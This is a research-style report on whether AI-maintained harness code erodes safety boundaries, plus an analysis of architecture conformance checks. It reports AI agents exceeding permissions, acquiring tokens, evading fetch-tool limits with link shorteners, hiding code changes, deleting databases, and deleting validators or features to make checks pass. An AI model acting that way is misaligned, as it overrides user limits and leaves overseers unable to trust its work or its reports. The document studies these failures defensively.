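In spring 2026, a limit Anthropic had added to stop Claude Code's interface from freezing left some user-set prohibitions unenforced, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026).

The security firm Adversa AI found the flaw and called it "a bug in the security policy enforcement code". This is unusually direct evidence because the fault lay in the permission gate, not the model's behavior. In Adversa's tests, Claude refused some obviously malicious commands by itself, but the gate exists for cases where the model doesn't refuse.

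The slow interface was much easier to notice than the flaw, because users saw their screens freeze but got no message when their prohibitions stopped working. A developer could confirm that the fix worked, release it and hear no complaints. Tests for the freeze and for prohibitions in ordinary use would have passed. Only a test of prohibitions in the cases that the new limit affected would have failed.

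Whoever wrote the limit had thought about safety. In a code comment, they called the new behaviour a "safe default" and argued that legitimate users would not run into the limit. That is a reasonable basis for a performance fix, but a security check also has to work against attackers. The comment may have reassured anyone who reviewed the change.

A change like this needs no new import, so a count of architectural smells would probably have missed it. It still violated a safety boundary, because the user had stated a rule and the gate did not apply it. However, one violation is not erosion as Li and colleagues use the term.

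Deny rules probably matter more now that people approve fewer actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start by default in auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions. A user's deny rules still apply in that mode, and they are among the few limits that don't depend on the judgement of a person or a model when the agent acts.

On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally published a file that let outsiders reconstruct Claude Code's source, about 512,000 lines, and Adversa reported the flaw within days. The timing suggests that reading the source helped Adversa find the flaw, although SecurityWeek does not make that connection. Outsiders can't read the harnesses that AI companies use only internally, so a similar fault there could last longer and never become public. The lack of other clear cases is therefore only weak evidence that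 such faults are rare.

### Who wrote the change

SecurityWeek attributes the limit to Anthropic but does not identify who wrote it. An AI may well have done so. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written a line of code in months and relied on the company's model instead. But the limit could predate his reliance on the model, and even a very high share of AI-written code would not show who wrote this particular change.

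An engineer might have chosen the limit and asked Claude to implement it, or Claude might have proposed it and an engineer approved it after a quick look. To judge whether AI maintenance makes such mistakes more likely, we would need to know who made the decision, what instructions they had and how carefully anyone reviewed the result.

### What Anthropic says about models and safety-relevant work

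Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 warns that if AI developers or governments rely on models to write large amounts of critical code, the models might insert security vulnerabilities and exploit them. The report does not find that this has happened. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* gives the overall risk rating as "very low but not negligible".

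According to the same report, Anthropic did observe Opus 4.6 sometimes acquiring authentication tokens aggressively during internal pilot use. This is partly evidence about boundaries, since an agent can acquire a token only if some route to it is open. A boundary failed only if the designers had meant to close that route, since otherwise there was no boundary to erode.

Concealment would make such cases harder to investigate. Anthropic has published case studies in which agents pursued their own motivation against a user's instructions, including by altering records and hiding a code change. If an agent did this while editing a permission gate, the project's history might mislead investigators about why the gate changed.

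Anthropic also uses models to search for safety failures, as it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In July the company ran an agentic search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and they contained a fourth incident.

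The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned these for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. People could not have read that many transcripts, so using a model made the search possible. But the July search had left a gap, which Anthropic discovered only because it was preparing the data for someone else.

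### Misconfigured tests and misbehaving models

When an AI system reaches something it shouldn't, the boundary may be faulty, the model may have misbehaved, or both. Code maintenance can explain only a faulty boundary.

Several accounts that Anthropic published in 2026 help to separate the two. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* covers less serious behaviour that the company disclosed in October. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* concerns a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

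| Case | State of the limits | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Four cybersecurity evaluations | A misconfiguration connected a supposedly offline test to the internet | Gained unauthorised access to outside systems |
| UK AI Security Institute test | The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the model's cyber safeguards | Took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs |
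| Internal evaluations of unreleased models | The sandboxes had various misconfigurations | Made use of them, but compromised nothing outside |
| Actions disclosed in October | Limits in a web-fetching tool, and tokens or fees that restricted access to data | Worked around them |

The first case involves both kinds of fault. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false. The same partner built all four evaluations, so the incidents may share one set-up error and shouldn't count as four independent boundary failures. They would be examples of erosion only if the environment had once been offline and a later change had connected it, not if it had been set up wrongly from the start.

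In the institute's test, by contrast, the internet connection worked as the testers intended, but Mythos 5 still went beyond the scope of the task in about a fifth of the runs. A serious incident can therefore occur without any fault in the boundary code, so a list of incidents is a poor measure of that code's condition.

In the internal evaluations that ran inside its own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking the sandbox boundary to reach outside resources. The misconfigurations suggest that settings were a weaker point than the sandbox's code. This resembles the example service, where one line in a settings file was enough to load part of `broker` into `planner`. However, Anthropic monitored transcripts of what models did, so it would probably miss a misconfiguration that no model had used yet, and there could be more misconfigurations than it found.

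The October report lists four kinds of action by Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. The last is the most relevant here because the fetch tool is part of the harness. The tool's design may have been incomplete, with limits that never covered shortened links, or a later change may have removed a check that did cover them, which would be the kind of decay at issue. The behaviour alone doesn't show which happened.

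Anthropic says the actions in these categories had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. It still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). The company also said that alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use.

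This response relies on the environment to impose limits that Anthropic had partly left to the model's judgement. It also makes configuration more important, since the four serious incidents happened in tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic has added a classifier as a second barrier, and this software will also need maintenance. If a model unexpectedly obtains internet access or aggressively probes its test environment, the classifier should block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

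### What users report about coding agents

The largest collection of incidents comes from users of coding assistants. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, gathered 16,586 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 projects, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which reports seemed relevant, which left 789. Human reviewers then confirmed 547 real safety failures and labelled each with one or more categories. Four of the categories are closest to the subject here:

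| Category | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation bypass | 100 | An agent left its permitted folder and changed source files in another repository |
| Secrets leakage | 44 | An agent fixing a login error searched the user's computer for credentials, which ended up in an outside service's logs |
| Architectural degradation | 25 | An agent added outdated wrappers to a deployment script instead of updating the existing function |
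| Evasive repair | 13 | An agent cleared an error by commenting out the validation code that had caused it |

Evasive repair would be especially worrying in a permission gate. If an agent repaired a failing check in `policy` this way, it would remove the protection along with the error. Evasive repair accounts for only about 2% of the reports, but users can report only what they notice, and a missing check often causes no visible problem.

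The authorisation bypasses have different causes, so they aren't all direct evidence of failed boundaries. A model may find a way around a rule that the harness applies correctly, or the harness may fail to apply the rule. Al Hasan and Biswas tried to separate model faults from harness faults in only 15 reports, and attributed nine to the model and six to the harness. Even if we treat those 15 as a random sample, the harness's share could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. A harness fault also doesn't show that maintenance caused it, since the rule may never have worked.

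More than 65% of the reports arose during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. Maintaining a harness involves plenty of both, but the high share may just reflect how often users ask agents to do these tasks. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they collected confirmed failures and have no count of successful sessions, so they can't estimate how likely a task is to fail.

Nearly 60% of the incidents were rated high or critical in severity. People are more likely to report a deleted database than a small annoyance, so this doesn't mean that most agent failures are severe. The incidents also took place in users' own projects, so they show what coding agents sometimes do to software, including its checks, but not how often agents do it to an AI company's safety code.

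Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 141 of the incidents partly to agents treating sensitive files, such as an authentication module or a file of secrets, like any other file. They inferred this from users' descriptions, usually without a record of the agent's steps, so it is better treated as a hypothesis. It seems relevant to safety code because, if it is right, an agent could remove an odd-looking check from `broker` as casually as it would edit a date formatter.

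Sometimes a person removes the safeguard. Nolan describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a website's database, which held years of course data, while Claude Code was updating the site. A small setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat the live system as safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent both make and carry out the changes. Those checks were part of his own workflow, and nobody had altered Claude Code's permission gate. He later recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff.

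Nolan's account of outages at Amazon shows how hard it can be to establish an AI's role in an outage, even with internal records. Company documents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents, according to CNBC. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

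### Could these be ordinary bugs?

A sceptic could accept all these cases and still see nothing unusual in them. Programmers made performance fixes with bad side effects long before coding agents existed. Claude Code has more than half a million lines of code, and one serious flaw in its permission gate would be unsurprising even if people had written every line.

The Claude Code case cannot refute this, because a single event is too little to estimate a rate with any precision. If such flaws occur independently and exactly one occurred in a given period, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. We also don't know how many changes the permission code went through, or how many of them an AI wrote.

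Some figures for software in general suggest that AI-written code has more flaws than human-written code. Nolan cites the code review firm CodeRabbit's analysis of 470 pull requests, which found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code. The security firm Apiiro reported roughly ten times as many security issues from developers who used AI as from those who didn't. Both firms have a commercial interest in the problem, and they probably counted different things, since their ratios differ so much. Ghimire and Damian's comparison of broken dependency rules is closer to the subject but was too small to show a difference.

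Maintenance can also strengthen a boundary. Anthropic's redesign of Managed Agents and OpenAI's first change to Codex's environment variables both made credentials harder for an agent to reach. A fair account of maintenance should include improvements like these, but they attract less attention than vulnerabilities do.

Agents could add to the improvements by finding and fixing flaws. The AI assistants in Liu and colleagues' study added more security issues than they removed, but they were mostly doing other work. An agent assigned specifically to look for holes in a permission gate would probably do better, much as Claude reviewed millions of transcripts when Anthropic asked it to look for incidents.

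An AI company could test the sceptic's view with its own records. It would trace each known flaw in its permission, sandbox and credential code to the change that introduced it, and use session logs to establish whether an agent or a person wrote that change. It would then calculate how many flaws agents and people each introduced per change to the same files, and do the same for repairs. Any one company probably has too few serious flaws for a precise answer, so several would have to pool their results.

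## How many broken boundaries do automated architecture checks find?

Automated checks find most violations in which one module imports another, but few of any other kind. In the main accuracy study, ten checkers reported an average of about three-quarters of the dependencies in the test code. For the example service, an import check would catch two of the five changes that break credential isolation. It would miss the other three because they leak the credential without an import that the check can read.

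### How a conformance check works

Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan set out the basic procedure in *Software Reflexion Models* (1995), and later tools follow some version of it:

1. Someone maps files to modules. In the example service, every file in the folder `service/planner` belongs to `planner`.
2. A program reads the code and extracts its dependencies, such as an import of `broker` on line 14 of a file in `planner`.
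3. The program compares these dependencies with the ones the designers have allowed.
4. It reports the differences, ideally with the file and line of each.

A reflexion model sorts dependencies into three groups. A convergence is a dependency that the designers expected and the code has. A divergence is a dependency in the code that the designers didn't expect, which is what people usually mean by a violation. An absence is a dependency that the designers expected but the code lacks.

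For safety code, an absence can be the worst of the three. `planner` is supposed to call `policy` before it acts. If a refactoring removes that call and its import, a tool that checks only for forbidden imports will still pass the code. A reflexion model would report the absence, but only if `planner` no longer called `policy` anywhere. If `planner` calls `policy` for nine tools and skips it for a tenth, the dependency still exists, so the model would not report the missing call.

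Many teams now write their architecture rules as tests, which run whenever someone proposes a change. Ford, Parsons and colleagues (2022) call such tests "fitness functions" in *Building Evolutionary Architectures* and contrast them with manual reviews and architecture boards. ArchUnit, a free Java library, lets a developer state that only certain packages may use a given package. When code breaks the rule, the test fails with a message giving the rule, the offending method and the line number.

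ArchUnit analyzes compiled code, so it can check individual function calls as well as links between files. In a Java version of the example service, an ArchUnit rule could let `planner` call the function in `policy` that grants permission but not the functions that change the policy, a distinction that a rule about imports can't make.

### One rule for the example service

For Python, Import Linter's *Forbidden* contract checks that one set of modules does not import another. Suppose the designers split `broker` into `broker.api`, which other modules may use, and `broker.internal`, which reads credentials. The rule that `planner` never imports `broker`'s internals then looks like this:

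```
[importlinter]
root_package = service

[importlinter:contract:credentials]
name = planner must not reach the credential code
type = forbidden
source_modules =
  service.planner
forbidden_modules =
  service.broker.internal
ignore_imports =
  service.broker.api -> service.broker.internal
```

The exception in the last two lines is necessary because the tool also checks indirect imports by default. `planner` legitimately imports `broker.api`, which has to import `broker.internal` to attach a token to a request. Without the exception, the rule would fail immediately on code that works as designed.

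A developer in a hurry could suppress that failure with a different configuration setting, which allows all indirect imports. The check would then pass and still catch a direct import of `broker.internal` into `planner`, but it would miss an indirect import through `common`, the shared module that might later re-export the credential reader. It would therefore find one of the five example changes instead of two.

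Import Linter's *Contract types* also describes a "protected" contract, which lists the only modules that may import a given module directly. It suits the rule that only `broker` reads credentials, because it also applies to modules added later.

### Measured accuracy

*The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking* (Pruijt et al., 2017) tested ten checkers on a Java program written to contain 34 types of dependency. On average, the tools reported 77% of them. In one module of FreeMind, an open-source mind-mapping program, they reported an average of 72% of the dependencies. Results varied widely between tools, and all of them had room to improve.

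Pruijt and colleagues identified ten types of dependency that are hard to detect, and counted how often they occur in five open-source systems to show that they matter in practice. Inheritance can hide a dependency. Suppose `planner` reads a field called `token` from a public class in `broker`, and that class inherited the field from an internal one. According to ArchUnit's documentation, the compiled code records an access to the public class, although the field belongs to its parent. A checker has to trace the inheritance to find the real target, which it can do only if it has also loaded the parent class. Constants can hide a dependency too, because a Java compiler copies some of them straight into the code that uses them, and a tool that reads only the compiled files then misses the dependency.

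Python tools can also miss imports. Grimp, a library that builds import graphs, has an option to leave out imports that are only for type checkers and that the program normally skips when it runs. It identifies them only by the wording of the `if` statement around them. With this option on, Grimp would leave out any import under an `if` statement that tests a variable with the right name, even if the program did run that import.

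A more recent estimate covers real rules in real projects. Human reviewers confirmed 33 of the rules that Ghimire and Damian's import checker flagged as broken, and found a missed violation in five of the 40 passed rules they examined. If the same share applies to all 129 rules that passed, the checker missed about 16 broken rules and found roughly two-thirds of the total. Because the sample was only 40 rules, the true share found could be anywhere from about half to about four-fifths. The reviewers counted only ordinary import statements in production code, so the missed violations were of the kind the checker was built to find.

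False alarms were also common. Of the 51 rules that the program flagged as already broken when they were written, 18 were not. Of the 30 commits it flagged as adding a violation, 16 added none. Translation errors caused 15 of the 18 mistaken flags on rules, because the machine-readable version didn't match the written rule or left out an exception that the team had stated. In two other cases, the program read the code incorrectly and traced an import to the wrong place. A review of 100 commits that the program had not flagged found no missed violations.

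*Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications* (2024) evaluated tools that reconstruct the structure of programs made of many small services. Some failed to produce useful results. Four had a precision above 0.90, with a top score of 0.99, which means that almost everything they reported was really there. Precision doesn't measure how many dependencies a tool missed, which matters more for a safety boundary. A tool that reported only one dependency, correctly, would score 1.00, so these figures don't contradict the lower ones from Pruijt and colleagues.

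### What 77% means for five violations

If a codebase contains five violations and a checker has a 77% chance of finding each, the chance that it finds all five is 0.77<sup>5</sup>, or about 27%, assuming the misses are independent. The chance that it misses at least one is about 73%. At the 72% detection rate measured on FreeMind, the chance of missing at least one would be about 81%.

The misses are not independent, however, because a checker either handles a given type of dependency or doesn't, and it gives the same result every time it runs on the same code. In the extreme case, where all five violations are of one type, there is a 77% chance that a tool finds all five and a 23% chance that it finds none. A clean result is then more likely to be right than the independent calculation suggests, but when it is wrong, the tool has missed all five violations. Running the check again would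 not find them, and neither would adding a second tool that can't handle the same type.

The 77% figure may also be too low for simple violations. A single violation often involves several dependencies: a developer who calls `read_token` from `planner` normally has to import it first, so a checker that misses the call can still report the import. The benchmark was also designed to cover many types of dependency, including awkward ones, so it does not reflect how often each type occurs in ordinary code.

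The figure is far too high for other violations, because Pruijt and colleagues measured dependencies between pieces of code. A token that leaves through a log file isn't such a dependency, so an import checker has almost no chance of finding it.

### The five changes under three kinds of check

Two other methods can look for broken boundaries that an import check can't detect. Data-flow analysis traces values through the code without running it, to check whether a value from a given source, such as the function that returns the GitHub token, can reach a place it must not, such as a log. A runtime test starts the service with a fake but recognisable token, has it do the kind of work an agent would request, and then searches everything the agent can read for that token.

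The table shows the results of applying all three methods to each change in the example service on the day it goes in, using the import rule above with indirect imports checked. The service is invented, so the results are deductions from how the methods work.

| Change | Import check | Data-flow analysis | Runtime test with a fake token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `planner` imports `read_token` to check the expiry date | Caught: the import is forbidden | Caught only if the analysis treats `planner` itself as off limits, since the token goes no further yet | Missed: the model can't read the token yet |
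| `common` re-exports the credential reader | Caught: `planner` imports `common`, which now imports `broker.internal` | Missed: `planner` doesn't call the function yet | Missed, for the same reason |
| A new tool starts shell commands, which inherit the environment | Missed: no module of the service gains an import | Caught only if the analysis knows that new processes inherit variables | Caught if the test prints the environment |
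| `broker` logs failed requests with their headers | Missed: `broker` may read credentials | Caught if the analysis follows the token into the headers and treats the log as off limits | Caught if the test makes a request fail |
| A settings file loads part of `broker` by name | Missed: the name is in a settings file, not in an import line | Usually missed, for the same reason | Caught if the test uses the live settings and calls the new tool |

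The import check catches the two changes that open a route before anything has used it. This helps because the re-export through `common` is easiest to fix before other code depends on it. The runtime test catches the three changes that an import check can't detect, because it looks for the token regardless of how it got there.

Together they cover all five, but only if the runtime test prints the environment, forces a failure and uses the real settings file. A developer who could foresee each of those leaks might have avoided causing them. Running the service's whole test suite with the fake token in place, then searching the output, makes the test less dependent on foresight. Even then, a plain text search would miss a token that the program had encoded or split in two.

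Data-flow analysis is the only one of the three that could find the logging leak without triggering a failed request. It requires more preparation than the import check because someone has to list the sources and the forbidden destinations. If the list omits the project's log folder, the analysis will trace the token to the log and report nothing.

### Rules that nobody wrote or nobody can check

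Automated architecture checks assume that a team has stated its rules. *On the Benefit of Automated Static Analysis for Small and Medium-Sized Software Enterprises* (2016) describes an attempt to check the architecture of several companies' systems. Two had no documented architecture to check against. In a third, the components connected only while the program was running, so the static analysis found almost no dependencies between them. The method worked without technical problems on two systems, where the analysis took less than ten seconds, so computing time is evidently not the obstacle.

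Coding agents have encouraged developers to write more down, but not much of it can be checked automatically. Ghimire and Damian examined context files from 3,346 projects, and only 115 had a dependency rule that a program could test. They found 357 sentences stating such a rule, but could turn only 176 into checks. Some of the others referred to parts of the system that didn't correspond clearly to any folder. They also cite a study of three industrial projects whose architects wanted kinds of rules that common tools don't cover.

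The same difficulty applies to the example service's fourth rule, that modules can only append to `audit`. A check could forbid every module from calling a function named `delete_entry`, but it wouldn't detect a clean-up script that deletes the log file through the operating system.

Rules can also stop working without anyone deciding to drop them. If a team renames the package that a rule refers to, the rule may no longer match any code, so it can't find violations. For this reason, ArchUnit by default fails any rule that matches no classes, though a team can turn this check off for one rule or for all of them.

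### Exceptions and baselines

Every practical checker lets developers exempt violations. In Import Linter, a developer can add the offending import to the contract's list of ignored imports so that it no longer causes the contract to fail. The developer who imports `read_token` into `planner` can add this exception in the same change. By default, the tool reports an error when an exception no longer matches any import, but it gives no reminder about exceptions that still match real violations.

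ArchUnit's exceptions can be much broader. A team can list text patterns in a file called `archunit_ignore_patterns.txt`, and the tool ignores every violation whose message matches one. The documentation gives the example of a class called `LegacyService` that breaks many rules. A pattern with that name suppresses every violation that mentions the class, including violations of rules added later. If someone added a pattern for `broker` because an old naming or layering rule reported too many violations, the credential rule would stop working too.

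Old projects need a more systematic approach, because a new rule can turn up hundreds or thousands of existing violations. ArchUnit lets developers freeze the rule. On the first run, it records every current violation in a store, which by default consists of plain text files. Later runs report only violations that are not in the store. When a developer fixes a recorded violation, the tool removes it from the store and will report it if it returns.

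Freezing a rule works well for a gradual clean-up. In the project that Ghimire and Damian found importing a banned JSON library in 107 places, a frozen rule would have accepted those 107 imports and rejected the next one. But freezing is a poor fit for credential isolation, because one open route is enough to expose the credential. If `planner` already reads the token when the team introduces the rule, the frozen check will keep passing even though `planner` can still read it. The pass shows only that there are no new violations, but people could easily take it to mean that `planner` can't read the token.

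ArchUnit can also miss an old violation that has become more serious, because it recognises violations by their descriptions of what calls what, ignoring line numbers. Suppose the store contains a call from `planner` to an internal `broker` function that returns an account's name. If somebody later changes the function to return the whole account record, including the token, the description stays the same and the check passes. Conversely, renaming the method that makes the call changes the description, so the old violation should appear as a new one. This gives the team a reason to update the store just to get rid of the noise.

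The store is easy to update because a setting called `freeze.refreeze` makes ArchUnit accept the current state of the code and report success. Apache tells contributors to Flink, a data-processing program, to rework a change that causes a violation if they can, and to report the rule if they think it is wrong. To record a new violation, a contributor turns the setting on, runs the tests again and turns it off. But the setting accepts every current violation of the frozen rules, so a contributor who means to record one harmless exception could also record a dangerous one. The only trace would be an extra line in a text file, which a reviewer might not read.

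Small mistakes in the settings can also hide violations. A comment in an Apache configuration file warns that if developers omit a particular setting, "future violations of the rule will not be considered as violations". ArchUnit's documentation recommends that automated builds never create a new store of accepted violations, and the tool does not allow this by default. Otherwise, a build that couldn't find the existing store would record any violations it found in a new one and pass.

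Running a check on every change still seems much better than running it occasionally. Ghimire and Damian note that teams seldom fix the violations that conformance tools find, but can catch and fix them before release when a check runs automatically on each change. For a safety boundary, it is probably sensible to accept existing violations of ordinary design rules as a baseline where necessary, but to allow no baseline for the few rules that protect credentials, permissions and logs, because the boundary isn't in place while violations of those rules remain.

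### Language models as checkers

Language models could help with rules that exist only as prose. Ghimire and Damian summarise three ways researchers have tried this. Su and colleagues asked models to find code that violates architecture decision records, which are short documents explaining a team's design decisions. The models did well when the decision was visible in the code. Lucena and colleagues used models to turn design rules that developers had discussed in pull requests and bug reports into executable tests. Sharma's ContextCov compiles the constraints in an agent's instruction files into static checks, and Sharma tested their enforcement on a benchmark.

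In Su and colleagues' approach, the model judges the code directly, so its answer may vary between runs. The other two approaches use the model to write a check, which an ordinary program then runs. The check gives the same answer every time, and a person can read it before relying on it, but any mistake the model makes in writing the check affects every run.

Ghimire and Damian's study gives some idea of how common such mistakes are, because they used Claude Opus 5.5 to translate developers' sentences into machine-checkable rules. A second person accepted 34 of the 40 translations they reviewed, although five of the six disagreements arose from details that the review sheet didn't show. Among 80 rules that the checker had passed, only two translations failed to express the whole sentence. Among the 51 rules flagged as broken, 15 were bad translations. The difference is partly due to selection,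 because a rule that forbids too much tends to raise a false alarm, while a rule that forbids too little passes without alerting anyone. The two faulty rules that passed are therefore a greater worry for a safety boundary than the 15 false alarms, which somebody would investigate.

The model was useful for finding rules. A keyword search for sentences that contained both a restriction, such as "never", and a word such as "import" returned 952 sentences, but only 28% of them were dependency rules. The search also missed a fifth of the sentences that the rules in the final sample came from.

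The study also had the model search each repository for violations in two separate sessions with different prompts. The model proposed a verdict and cited the file and line as evidence, and a person made the final decision. This process found the five violations that the import checker had missed, which suggests that a model and a conventional checker make different mistakes and are worth combining. The number of violations that both missed is unknown, because the reviewer mainly checked the evidence the model cited and did not search every codebase from scratch.

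The two sessions agreed more often when more of the rule was explicit. On questions of fact, such as whether a folder exists, they gave the same answer for at least 94% of items. Agreement was 84% for rules flagged as broken when written, where the answer depends on what the author meant. In a pilot on 40 rules that seemed to hold, it was only 78%, with a kappa of 0.39. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The disagreements came from cases that the instructions didn't cover, such as whether code loaded by name while the program runs counts as an import. After Ghimire and Damian settled those cases in writing, agreement on the same 40 rules rose to 95% and kappa to 0.72. The improvement would probably be smaller on new rules, because these 40 were the ones that had exposed the gaps. Two sessions of the same model can also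 agree on a wrong answer.

The example service has the same gap. Its rule that `planner` never imports `broker`'s internals doesn't mention settings files that load them by name. The designers would surely say the rule covers these files, but a model has to guess unless they add a sentence to make that clear.

Other rules are implicit because nobody has written them down. A model that checked the logging change against the service's four rules would correctly find no violations. It would do better if it were given the purpose behind the rules, for example that nothing the agent can read may ever contain a usable credential. Even then, it would need information that the agent can open files in the project folder, and this may be recorded only in the sandbox's settings, outside the code under review.

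Inferring unwritten rules from past behaviour is less reliable. Ghimire and Damian cite work by Maffort and colleagues, who used simple heuristics on a project's version history to find likely violations without a formal model of the architecture. On three systems, between 54% and 63% of the reported violations were real. That could be accurate enough for a list that an architect reads once a quarter, but a check that blocks changes needs to be more accurate, because developers will soon look for a way around it if about four in ten alarms are false.

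## Do the checks still work when a coding agent responds to them?

In experiments, coding agents given the findings of a conformance check fixed rule violations far more often than agents without them. But they sometimes cleared a finding by deleting the code that caused it, which is a serious problem if that code protects something. A developer usually knows what a rule is for or can ask, while an agent has only the finding, the code and whatever the project has written down.

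### Repairs with and without findings

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) prepared 30 pull requests for ten open-source projects in five languages, each adding a small feature. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of them and left the other five correct. A few defects were visible from the code alone, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Most broke project rules that aren't evident from the code. One was a module in the data layer that imported a web route, and another was a new command without the test the project requires.

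Claude Code then tried to repair the pull requests, using a small model (Haiku 4.5), a medium one (Sonnet 5.5) and a large one (Fable 5.1). In one set-up, the agent worked alone, with instructions to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. In the other, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. The findings included the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch. The agent got a second attempt if findings remained.

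The table covers the 25 defective pull requests, with five runs on each. A run counts as a repair only if the defect is gone, the code compiles and the new feature is still there.

| Model | Repaired, alone | Repaired, with findings | Runs that removed the feature, alone | Runs that removed the feature, with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
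| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

Almost all of the gain came from rules that an agent couldn't see in the code. Before the compile check, agents working alone had repaired 44 of 45 runs with visible defects but only 37 of 135 with broken architecture rules. When given findings, they repaired 121 of those 135, so they could usually make the repair once they knew about the rule.

Wynter's company sells CodeAssure. The checker also had each project's rules in advance, including the types of rule the planted defects broke. A real project with incomplete rules would gain less. The two set-ups also differed in their instructions and number of attempts, so the findings may not account for the whole difference. But Wynter wrote the defects and scoring rules before running any agent, and published the outcome of every run.

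Nine free analysis tools together found 8 of the 31 defects, while CodeAssure found at least part of every one. The free tools ran with standard settings and no project rules, so the comparison shows the value of writing the rules down but is weak evidence of which product analyses code better. The Rust compiler and its companion tool found 6 of the 8, partly because some forbidden dependencies created a cycle that stopped the program from building.

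*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) reports similar benefits from a project in which one developer rebuilt an internal dashboard with AI. The agent had almost no written guidance on code quality, but "sensors" gave it feedback while it worked. One of these tools checked dependency rules, for example that code for calling outside services never imports the layer above it, and its error messages explained how the layers fit together. The agent broke the rules a handful of times and corrected itself after reading the messages. The rules also helped it tidy a folder structure that had become haphazard.

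*ContextCov* (2026) applies the same idea to rules in instruction files. For example, an agent asked to add a small file-path utility might put it next to the code that needs it, even though the project keeps such utilities in its lowest layer. The tool flags the violation as soon as the agent tries to create the file, before other code depends on it.

The dashboard account has no comparison group, and its author worries that passing checks could create "a false sense of security". A separate AI review of the dashboard found authentication code inside a component that was meant only to connect modules. That code switched to mock data when a user wasn't logged in, and a developer adding a new page could easily have missed it.

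### Deleting the code that breaks the rule

Working alone, Fable removed the new feature in 35% of runs. Removing the feature satisfies an instruction to fix any problems the pull request introduces, because it removes the problems too. If Wynter had scored only whether the defect was gone, Fable alone would have reached 80% and Sonnet alone 72%, although Sonnet made slightly more real repairs.

CodeAssure discourages this by reporting a new finding when the agent deletes a file that the pull request added. Wynter repeated the experiment with that check turned off. The number of runs in which the agent removed the feature rose from 7 to 19 for Haiku, from 2 to 29 for Sonnet and from 0 to 17 for Fable. Their repair rates fell to 54%, 70% and 85%, though for Fable the drop could be due to chance. Sonnet removed the feature almost as often when given the remaining findings as when given none.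 Telling an agent exactly what is wrong therefore doesn't ensure that it will keep the surrounding code.

The deletion check looks for missing or emptied files, so it can miss smaller removals. In two Python pull requests, the data-description layer imported code from the service layer above it, which the project's rules forbid. A validator, which is code that rejects bad data, needed that import. In 21 runs that had initially counted as repaired, the agent deleted the validator and kept the rest of the file. This satisfied the layering rule, but nothing applied the validation any more. Eight of these runs had the deletion check turned on.

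The same could happen to a safety boundary. Suppose `broker` in the example service refuses to send a credential to any website that isn't on an approved list, and imports `policy` to read the list. The designers later decide that `broker` must not import `policy`, and the checker reports the import. A good repair would have the service's start-up code pass the list to `broker`. A shorter repair would delete both the refusal and the import, since `broker` would no longer need the list. The check would then pass, comments would still reach GitHub, and tests that only contact approved websites would still pass.

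CodeAssure's deletion check covers only files that the pull request added, so it wouldn't detect the removal of protective code, which is often old and may be a few lines in a larger file. Users probably wouldn't notice a missing refusal either.

A rule against a dependency therefore needs a matching test that the protection still works. For `broker`, the test would try to reach an unapproved website and fail unless `broker` refuses the request. Mutation testing can show whether a project has such tests by making small deliberate changes to the program and checking whether any test fails. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, one file had 100% statement coverage, but the tests missed 13 of these changes. For a permission gate, the most useful change to try is deleting a refusal.

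### When the findings are incomplete

One of Wynter's pull requests added a required parameter to a shared function but left four existing calls without it. CodeAssure reported only one of the four. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, and the checker then had nothing left to report. Without the checker, Haiku had fixed all four calls every time. The larger models avoided the problem by giving the parameter a default value, which made all the old calls valid again.

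This happened on a single pull request, and CodeAssure now reports all four calls. But every checker misses some violations, and an agent that treats the findings as a complete list will leave those in place. If an import check reports that `planner` uses `broker`'s `read_token` function, an agent might remove the import and never look at the log file where `broker` writes the same token.

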